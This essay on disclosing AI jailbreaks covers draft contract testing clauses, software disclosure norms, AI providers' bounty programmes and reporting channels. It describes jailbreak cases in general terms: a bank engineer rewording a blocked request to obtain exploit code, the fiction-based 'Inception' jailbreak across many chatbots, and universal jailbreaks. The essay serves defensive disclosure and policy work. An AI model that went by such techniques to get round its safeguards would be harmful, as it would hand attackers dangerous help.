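DORA also covers only risks to the firm's own technology and operations. A bank would have a strong case for testing its AI agent and the model behind it if an attacker could trick the agent into sending money to the wrong account. Its case under DORA would be much weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone attack a stranger's network, because the bank's own operations are not at risk. The law does not create a general right to publish test results either.

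Financial supervisors can oversee the cloud companies more easily than they can oversee the AI developers. In November 2025 European authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which puts those suppliers under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The Pentagon's demand

Most customers that dislike a provider's limits have to accept them, find a way around them or leave. The US Department of Defense openly tried to persuade Anthropic to remove its limits. The Department wanted terms that allowed "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on forbidding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) dates Anthropic's resulting "supply chain risk" designation to February 27, 2026.

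OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said publicly that it had kept three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies. How much OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon depends on their exact wording, because a limit that only repeats existing law still allows every lawful use.

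The dispute was still under discussion in June, when David Sacks denied that it had prompted the order against Fable 5. Anthropic has not publicly given up its position. Its November 2026 Usage Policy still forbids tracking people without their consent and putting weapons on autonomous platforms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. This leaves room for a compromise, though the policy does not show whether the Pentagon would accept one.

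The Pentagon was negotiating over what it could use the model for, which is separate from testing the safeguards. A customer allowed to use a model for every lawful purpose could still have a request blocked, and could still breach its contract by getting around the block. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, approved in April, shows what a powerful buyer can obtain. OpenAI kept the ban on bypassing safety measures but can no longer suspend an agency merely for breaking the agreement. It may do so only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency. An agency that tests a safeguard without permission would therefore still be in breach, but would be less likely to lose access to the model.

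### A workable testing clause

A testing clause has to give customers enough freedom to find weaknesses without giving attackers an excuse. The draft below borrows Microsoft's rule that a tester must stop after breaking through. Its time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | Terms in plain words |
|---|---|
| Scope | The customer may try to get past the safeguards in its own products and test accounts. It may not copy the model, reach other customers' data, disrupt the service or seek help with weapons of mass destruction. It stops once it has confirmed a weakness. |
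| Notice | The customer registers its test accounts and a contact person, but does not need approval for each test. An employee who finds a weakness by accident may repeat the request up to 20 times to confirm it. |
| Data handling | The customer uses no real client data, restricts access to harmful outputs and deletes them when the case closes. The provider uses the report only to assess and fix the weakness and to warn others who need to know. |
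| Reporting deadline | The customer reports within three working days, or within 24 hours if someone seems to be exploiting the weakness. The provider confirms receipt within two working days and gives its assessment within 14 days. |
| Embargo | Neither side publishes the weakness for 90 days unless both agree. After that the customer may describe it, but without working prompts. |
| Authorities | The customer may warn a regulator or security agency at any time. It sends the provider the same information at the same time unless the law forbids this. |
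| No retaliation | The provider and the cloud host will not sue, suspend or drop the customer because of a test or report that follows these rules. If either ends the contract within a year of a report, it must show another reason. |

The clause should also state that it overrides the usage policy, because otherwise the ban on jailbreaking could still apply. The rule on authorities would have helped in June, when the public could not tell what Anthropic had learned about Amazon's finding before the government acted. Amazon could still have gone to the Treasury just as quickly, but Anthropic would have had the same facts on the same day.

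Suppose a bank uses Claude through Bedrock to review its payment software. On Monday an engineer rewords a blocked request and gets code that exploits a flaw in the software. She repeats the request 20 times, and it works six times. Under the standard terms, each repetition may count as an intentional bypass, for which Anthropic or Amazon could suspend the bank's account. The bank has until Thursday to report the weakness under the clause, and both companies have promised not to punish the bank.

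Suppose Anthropic replies two weeks later that the request was within the safety margin and needs no fix. The bank disagrees because it suspects the same wording would work on much harder targets. But the clause required the bank to stop testing once it had confirmed the weakness, so it cannot find out. The two sides could then have the same argument as Anthropic and the government, because the test was too easy to show how serious the weakness is.

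The draft therefore also needs to say that if the parties disagree about severity, the provider must either run the further tests the customer proposes or let the customer run them on software they both agree to use. The bank would then get an answer without attacking anyone else's systems. Meanwhile, it could warn its supervisor and, after 90 days, publish a description.

A dishonest customer could still register an account and collect exploits while claiming to test safeguards, but it would have to give its name and mark its own traffic for review, which most criminals would rather avoid. The clause also does not protect an honest customer from a fix that blocks its ordinary work.

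## How software vulnerability disclosure works and where it fits AI models

A 90-day embargo, like the one in the draft clause, is common in the software industry. Finders and vendors have argued for decades about when to publish a weakness, but most now accept coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of telling the vendor about it before telling the public.

### From discovery to publication

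Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) involves a finder, a vendor and sometimes an outside coordinator, which passes on reports and helps the two sides agree. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide advises vendors on each step of the process.

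Suppose an engineer at an insurance company notices that a database program sometimes shows her another user's records. She should test only enough to confirm the flaw, without copying or changing any data. She writes to the security contact listed on the vendor's website, describing the flaw and the damage an attacker could do. She may add a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA advises vendors to keep such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. But a business customer could easily contact support first, because it already knows the staff there.

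The vendor should confirm receipt within a set time, such as two or three business days. Its staff then reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix, or offer a stopgap such as a change of settings. Ideally they also look for similar flaws elsewhere in the product and let the finder check the fix. The embargo lasts throughout this work. The two sides can adjust its length, but a longer embargo isn't always safer, because attackers may find the flaw on their own.

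Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory, often crediting the finder. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it. CISA opposes blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government funded it in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, and CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* dates its coordination work from that year. A finder can turn to CERT/CC when a vendor doesn't answer or when several vendors' products have the same flaw. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish reported vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether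 or not a fix existed (CERT/CC 2000).

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days as the normal wait before publication. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It can also decline a case. If the vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too, so readers can compare the two views. Readers couldn't make that comparison in the dispute over Fable 5 because Amazon's paper stayed private.

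### Companies that report flaws in other companies' products

Large companies already report flaws in software they depend on, much as a customer might report a failed AI safeguard. Microsoft has privately sent such reports to other vendors since August 2008, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities*. Its first two public advisories, in April 2011, concerned Google's Chrome and Opera, which competed with Microsoft's own browser. Microsoft says its engineers notice some of these flaws during their regular work.

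A company that acts as a finder usually publishes an outbound disclosure policy, which tells vendors what to expect. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* applies to a team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws. Microsoft (2011) set out its approach as finder, coordinator and vendor. Meta's policy covers flaws in outside code and systems, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) expressly includes flaws that its staff find while using or evaluating a supplier's software.

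| Finder | Time for the vendor | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days to release a fix, then 30 days before details appear | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| Microsoft | No fixed deadline | May warn the public early if details leak, attacks begin or the vendor does not respond |
| Meta | 21 days to respond, 90 days to fix | Sooner if attacks are under way or the vendor sits on a finished fix; later if its release cycle requires |
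| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | May publish without consent if attacks are under way, the vendor is unresponsive or the public interest requires it |

Google has the strictest policy. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft (2015) complained that this felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer for it. The next month Google introduced a 14-day grace period. It has otherwise kept its 90-day deadline, which Google Project Zero still listed for new reports in November 2026. Since July 2025 the team has also announced that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the vendor and product but giving no details (Willis, 2025).

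A disclosure policy without a deadline lets the finder adapt to each case, but also favor partners over rivals. A fixed deadline would make it harder for companies like Amazon and Google to protect an investment by delaying disclosure or to hurt a competitor by publishing early.

Meta generally refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement about a flaw it has reported, but its policy does not override its contracts. A customer with a similar policy would still be bound by the AI provider's terms. OpenAI reserves the right to report a flaw in another vendor's product to CISA or a similar body without the vendor's consent, and may do so instead of telling the vendor. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have less freedom because they must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

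### Evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes

The best-known study is Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang's *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to about 27.

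Nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so differences between the two groups could distort the result. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data released by Arora and colleagues for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

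To allow for this, the post fits a statistical model that includes severity and the type of vendor. It concludes that privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer to patch on average. But the variable the post describes as private disclosure has a positive coefficient, which in this kind of model means faster patching. Either the post describes the variable the wrong way round or its conclusion is backwards. The model also fits the data poorly, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the original study.

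Google's own records are more persuasive. Google Project Zero (2019), in figures updated to July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days, then fixed 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) in the next two weeks. This burst of fixes around the deadline is hard to explain unless vendors were trying to meet it.

Google let vendors choose the timing for over a decade before it set deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Vendors may have become faster partly for reasons other than the deadlines, and there was no comparison group to test this. Google Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Some of Google's success may therefore have come from vendors delaying other finders' reports, and a small customer that set the same deadline might get a slower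 response than Google did.

Publication doesn't guarantee a fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study in which 26.4% of 3,094 vulnerabilities remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. In another study, of Python packages, maintainers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after they were public, with a median delay of two months. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who cannot work faster just because a deadline has passed. Larger vendors probably do better. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites a finding that, since 2008, vendors had fixed 80% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

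Researchers need dates to measure how long each step of disclosure takes. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a system that records nine dates for each flaw, including when the vendor was told, when it replied and when it released a fix, but notes that vendors and coordinators seldom publish them. So far, AI providers seldom do either. For example, outsiders don't know when Amazon reported to Anthropic, so they cannot work out how long the response took.

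### Alibaba Cloud and Log4Shell

CVD assumes that the finder may choose whom to tell first, but in China a government rule limits that choice. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other products use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. On December 8, while Apache's volunteers were still preparing the fix, the engineer warned them that people in Chinese chat groups were discussing the flaw. The flaw became public the next day under the name Log4Shell, and attackers around the world began using it.

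Later that month, Chinese media reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed industry practice by telling Apache, but accepted that it had recognised the flaw's severity too late and had not shared the information in time.

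The Chinese rule had taken effect that September. It requires providers of network products to report flaws in their products to the ministry within two days of learning of them. It encourages people who find flaws to tell the vendor, and forbids them to give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the vendor. Alibaba Cloud was therefore free to tell Apache. It is less clear whether Alibaba Cloud also had to tell the ministry, because the flaw was in someone else's software but may also have been in services that Alibaba Cloud sold.

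Alibaba Cloud suffered for telling the maintainers and not its government, whereas Amazon took its finding to its government and the provider suffered.

A two-day rule gives officials time to protect important systems, but it also gives the government a supply of unfixed flaws that its own hackers could use. Foreign vendors have no way to check whether those hackers are using them.

### Leaks from early-warning programmes

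Vendors sometimes tell selected outsiders about a flaw before they tell the public. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies advance details of flaws that Microsoft is about to fix, so that their products can detect attacks from the day the fix is released. Any member could leak these details. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after demonstration code for a Windows flaw appeared online.

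In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a complete fix was available, and Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. It had not publicly established that a member was responsible when, the following month, it stopped giving advance demonstration code to members in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government. Members in those countries might have to pass on the details even if they had promised Microsoft to keep them confidential.

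Coordinators disagree about how widely to share vulnerability details before publication. CERT/CC may warn other vendors, trusted experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Google Project Zero normally refuses requests for early access, even from affected organisations, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. CISA likewise warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to fail.

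An early-warning list for jailbreaks would probably need to be even shorter than one for software flaws. A software flaw often takes an attacker days of work to exploit, but a leaked jailbreak may be a few paragraphs that anyone can paste into a chat window. If Anthropic told every Project Glasswing partner and several governments about a serious jailbreak, hundreds of people could soon have a copy.

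### Results that vary from run to run

Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now covers "content-related issues" as well as vulnerabilities, which suggests that Microsoft thinks the process can handle some failures of AI models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends that AI companies adopt much more of the process, including limited embargoes and an independent coordinator. Private reporting, prompt replies and credit for the finder need little adjustment for AI models, but the rules about proof, fixes and publication need more.

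A software flaw can usually be reproduced on demand, while a jailbreak may work in only six of 20 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 54%, so a report should give the number of attempts and successes, the model version and the settings. CISA suggests that vendors may prohibit repeated access to a system. This is sensible when a stranger is probing a server, but it is unworkable for jailbreaks because testers need repeated attempts to estimate the success rate.

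Checking a fix takes even more repetition. If the same prompt fails 20 times after the provider retrains its classifier, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The finder would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident the rate was below 1%.

Providers also have to decide how reliable a bypass must be before they act on it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty accepts certain attacks on its products only if they work at least half the time. Such a threshold saves staff from investigating flukes. Applied to jailbreaks, it would exclude a prompt that works one time in ten, although an attacker who tried that prompt 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate is a bigger obstacle if each failure is likely to get the attacker's account suspended.

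### Fixes that are partial and can do harm

A software vendor can normally fix a bug without removing the function that contained it, although the patch can break other things. An AI provider often can't block a jailbreak without also blocking legitimate use, because an attacker and a programmer may type identical requests. A strict deadline therefore encourages the wrong fix, since the quickest way to meet it is a crude classifier that blocks both users.

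The deadline is still worth keeping, because providers are tempted to delay just as software vendors are. But the provider's obligation when it expires has to change. The provider could either strengthen the safeguard and report how many more harmless requests the new version blocks, or explain why it has chosen not to strengthen it. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier would have been more informative if Anthropic had also reported how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. CISA's advice to let the finder check the fix is especially useful here, because a customer can run its ordinary work through the new classifier and see what it blocks.

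Google Project Zero has a good rule for flaws that a vendor calls invalid or not worth fixing. It stops treating them as vulnerabilities and publishes the details. An AI provider that places a bypass in the safety margin is making a similar claim, that the answers it lets through would do almost no harm, so the provider should have little objection to publication. If it does object, the finder has reason to doubt that the bypass is so minor.

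Even a good fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete. A correct software patch removes a bug for good, although Google Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or added a new flaw. Retraining a classifier makes a known jailbreak technique fail more often, but someone may later find a new wording that works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers jailbreaks unsuited to disclosure programmes because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. They counter that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

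Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Either way, the provider's final report would be more accurate if it stated how often the technique and close variations of it still succeed, rather than calling the problem "fixed". The provider should reopen the case if that rate rises again after an update.

A hosted model is easier to fix than installed software in one respect, because the provider can update the safeguards for every customer at once. The 30 days Google allows for users to install a patch therefore serve no purpose, though a shorter wait might still help the provider look for variations of the technique before it becomes public. Open-weight models, which users download and run themselves, are the hardest to fix because the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

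Public records also tend to omit flaws in hosted systems. OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. That makes sense for a catalogue that people use to find out what to update. But researchers and other providers would benefit from a public entry for each serious safeguard failure, even if customers had nothing to install.

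CVD's rule for active attacks needs a larger change to fit AI models. When attackers are already using a software flaw, the people who find it publish early so that users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the program. The likely victims of a jailbreak may not use the model, and a hospital, for example, can do little with the news that criminals have found a new way to get hacking help from Claude. The urgent warning should go to the provider, the authorities and any deployers whose products are exposed. A provider that hosts its model can also search stored records for earlier uses of the technique, which few software vendors can do, though it may need the customer's help if the customer holds the records.

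### One technique, several providers

Some jailbreaks work on models from more than one company. Longpre and colleagues found that the companies and organisations that receive reports do not share them with others by default, so the finder has to contact each affected provider separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, which suggests that this problem is not rare.

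Most of the software industry's long-standing procedure for handling shared flaws also applies to AI models. A coordinator tells all the affected vendors, keeps them in touch with one another and tries to get them to release their fixes at about the same time. The slowest vendor can therefore delay the others. Google normally enforces its disclosure deadlines, and had made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Jailbreaks built from public tricks are too easy to rediscover for an embargo that long. Since AI providers can update their own servers, a coordinator could reasonably set a shorter deadline and keep to it even if one provider was not ready.

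The finder may also be unable to tell which providers are affected. An engineer can test a software flaw on several programs in her own lab, but testing a jailbreak on a second provider's model probably breaches that provider's terms too. A coordinator with permission from all the providers could run the test for her. There is a precedent in CERT/CC, which already brings in vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected.

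### Evidence that is itself dangerous

People who find software vulnerabilities often publish a proof of concept after the embargo ends. Google Project Zero defends this practice, arguing that turning the code into a working attack nearly always takes substantial further work. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, and the answer it produces can itself be dangerous. Retraining the classifier does not make a model's explanation of how to build a chemical weapon any safer to publish.

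The report can therefore cause harm, even if it goes only to the provider. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in 2025, he included screenshots of harmful answers but redacted the evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave guidance on such images.

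A finder could avoid sending the worst material by giving the provider the account and the exact time of the request, and letting the provider look up the conversation in its own records. This works only if the provider has kept those records, so a customer with a zero-retention agreement would first have to agree with the provider on another secure way to share the material.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that non-disclosure agreements should keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential permanently, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected providers. Outsiders could then learn that a safeguard had failed and how long the provider took to respond, but they would have to rely on someone with access to the prompts to judge how serious the failure was.

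## Where customers can send reports and how providers respond

A customer that decides to report a jailbreak has to find someone who will accept the report. Companies and agencies set up most existing reporting channels to handle other problems, such as software bugs or offensive chatbot answers.

| Route | What it accepts | Who decides | What the reporter can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager | Whatever the customer raises | The team that the manager finds | Depends on the manager |
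| Security or safety inbox | Mostly software flaws, sometimes model problems | The provider | Sometimes only an automatic reply |
| Anthropic's open programme | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anthropic | A review, and freedom to publish at an agreed time |
| Closed bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI | Jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, from accepted participants | The provider | A grade, and a duty of secrecy |
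| Button in the product | A single bad answer | The provider | Usually nothing |
| CERT/CC | Flaws in any company's system | CERT/CC on publication, the provider on the fix | A public note, if CERT/CC takes the case |
| US government | No standing process for jailbreaks in June 2026 | The agency | No promised reply |

### Account managers

A bank's engineers who find a jailbreak in Claude might well tell their account manager at the vendor first, because they already know each other. The manager usually works in sales and has to find a colleague who can judge the report. If the bank buys Claude through Bedrock, the manager may work for Amazon, which would have to pass the report to Anthropic before anyone could retrain the safeguard classifier. Providers appear to have published no rules for reports that arrive through account managers.

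Personal contacts help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even so, he finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. A large customer can probably get similar attention through its account manager. But a phone call does not produce a case number, so the bank should also send its report to a channel that records when it arrived.

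### Security inboxes and feedback buttons

Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and Longpre and colleagues found that this causes confusion. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

A provider's security inbox may be the wrong place to report a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which concentrate on problems such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack in its programme for AI flaws, accepts reports of three and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. It would probably accept a report of a prompt that made Gemini reveal another customer's files, but not one that produced bomb-making instructions.

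Google says it has this policy because fixes require long-term work, and it relies on the reporting tools inside its products instead. The time needed is a good reason not to promise a quick fix, but Google could still accept detailed reports and reply to them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but does not guarantee that it will act on a submission. Neither tool lets users explain the method that produced the answer. Enterprise customers may not have the thumbs-down button, because their staff often use the model through the company's own software.

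SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a separate safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report the universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Few providers are likely to receive a more serious report, but one case doesn't show how SpaceXAI handles reports in general.

### Anthropic's open programme and the closed bounties

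According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers in August 2026 with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic had one programme for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks and a much stricter one for those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anyone can submit a jailbreak to the cyber programme, which Anthropic announced when the government lifted its order on Fable 5. The programme pays nothing and requires no non-disclosure agreement. People who submit jailbreaks may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other providers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it said it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the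 severity.

The weapons programme accepts only approved participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot see the criteria Anthropic uses to grade their work. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's bounty has similar terms, and its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

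Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure, since after June the company badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing supports this explanation. But Anthropic also has a safety reason to be stricter about biological weapons, because a leaked jailbreak could contribute to a very large number of deaths. That risk justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but it hardly justifies withholding the fact that a safeguard failed.

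The open programme suits the bank better because the bank already pays its engineers and does not need a reward. A permanent secrecy agreement under a closed programme could also stop it from warning another provider whose model it uses, because the closed programmes do not clearly allow such warnings. But the open programme covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a hospital whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would have to use another route. Anthropic announced the open programme for Fable 5 and has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the bank should check the current rules before it submits anything.

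Non-disclosure agreements put off some people who could find flaws, though nobody knows how many. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. One wrote that the subject interested them but that the agreement was a lot to ask.

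Pay matters more to independent researchers than to companies. Anthropic once warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Its cyber programme is unpaid, so it does little to remove that temptation.

### Grading, fixes and the fear of lawsuits

In all these programmes, the provider grades reports about its own model, often by unpublished criteria. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let reporters appeal to an independent expert. A developer would need its leaders' approval to overrule the expert, and would count the decision in published statistics. The bank could then contest a low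 grade without going to the press or the government.

People who report a flaw also have trouble finding out whether a fix works. The UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified severe cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that version itself. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get a proper re-test if a government institute cannot. The bank can rerun its own prompt if the provider allows it, but it will learn only whether that prompt still works.

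Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers who document their models' dangers may create evidence for negligence suits against them. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later backed away from the bill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that developers worry about liability, though it does not show that any provider ignored a report because of that worry.

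Ignoring a corporate customer's report also does little to protect the provider. The bank keeps a dated copy of its email, and if the jailbreak later causes harm, a court could treat that copy as proof that the provider was warned.

### CERT/CC and the complaint about Claude

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can publish a report without the provider's consent. It used this power in April 2025 for two jailbreaks that worked on many leading AI services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral as vulnerable to both, and Meta AI as vulnerable to one, called Inception, which used a fictional scenario to get past the safeguards. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6 and published its note 50 days later. It rated the jailbreaks as low in severity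 on their own, but warned that their wide reach made an attack more likely.

CERT/CC's note lists responses from seven companies, but six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had provided no statement. DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture, and CERT/CC recorded the company as "not affected" by Inception. Yet CERT/CC also wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, so some may have replied privately. A customer reading the note could not tell which services had a fix.

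Inception came up again in December 2026, when the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a security researcher's complaint (*Anthropic*, 2026). In July, he and colleagues from CERT had described seven jailbreaks. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before Anthropic's share offering, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports about it.

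The researcher is almost certainly Dave Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr links to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and a summary of that article, AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), names him as the person who found the jailbreaks. CERT/CC also credited him, under a slightly different spelling of his name, with reporting Inception in 2025. The unanswered reports in the December complaint are therefore his follow-ups. CERT/CC's note contains no statement from Anthropic, but that is a separate matter and does not prove that Anthropic ignored CERT/CC.

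The complaint is one person's account. If he is right, either Anthropic never fully fixed the weakness or it returned in a later model. A customer who is told that a jailbreak is "resolved" should ask which model versions the fix covers.

Some finders report to a third-party bounty programme such as Mozilla's 0DIN, which accepts reports about any company's model. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN says it had 11 working bypasses for a new Anthropic model on the day the model was released, compared with 130 and 91 for earlier releases. The fall suggests that the safeguards are improving.

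### Government agencies

Amazon's chief executive could raise his company's finding on a call with White House officials, but most customers have no such access. CISA has an online form, but Longpre and colleagues classify it as being for security incidents, so a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone may not qualify. The form also has at least 18 required fields.

*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), one researcher's uncorroborated account, reports that the researcher tried six Anthropic channels and eight US oversight bodies over 94 days without getting a response.

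An agency that does take up a report can act against the provider without consulting the customer. The bank might then learn the outcome from the news, when the model's other users do.

### One form for several recipients

The 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", by researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions, proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the system's three parts. People reporting flaws would use a standard template and follow good-faith rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Developers would promise not to sue them or ban their accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to all affected developers and keep a public record of known flaws and fixes.

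Longpre, one of the paper's lead authors, and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. They first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

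These counts describe what the systems allow, and developers may do less in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The survey appears to cover Anthropic's and OpenAI's general security forms but not their closed weapons bounties, which would explain why it counts both companies among those that allow disclosure.

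Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but to reproduce a flaw in Claude, for example, Anthropic also needs to know the version and whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product.

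The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that apply. The bank would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the bank answered yes only to the second, the form would ask about possible attackers. If the bank answered yes to the third, the form would stop the normal process and direct the bank to the proper authorities.

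The bank then names the model and describes the flaw. The form produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. For a flaw in Claude, these would include Anthropic and possibly CERT/CC and incident databases. The bank can download the report and send it itself, or choose recipients and have the system deliver it to all of them. FLARE-AI does not store the report on its servers by default.

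This could save a lot of work, because reporting one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC through their own forms means filling in at least 30 required fields, by the survey's counts. But a company should choose its recipients carefully, because some of the databases publish the reports they receive, and a report about a bank's software may contain confidential details.

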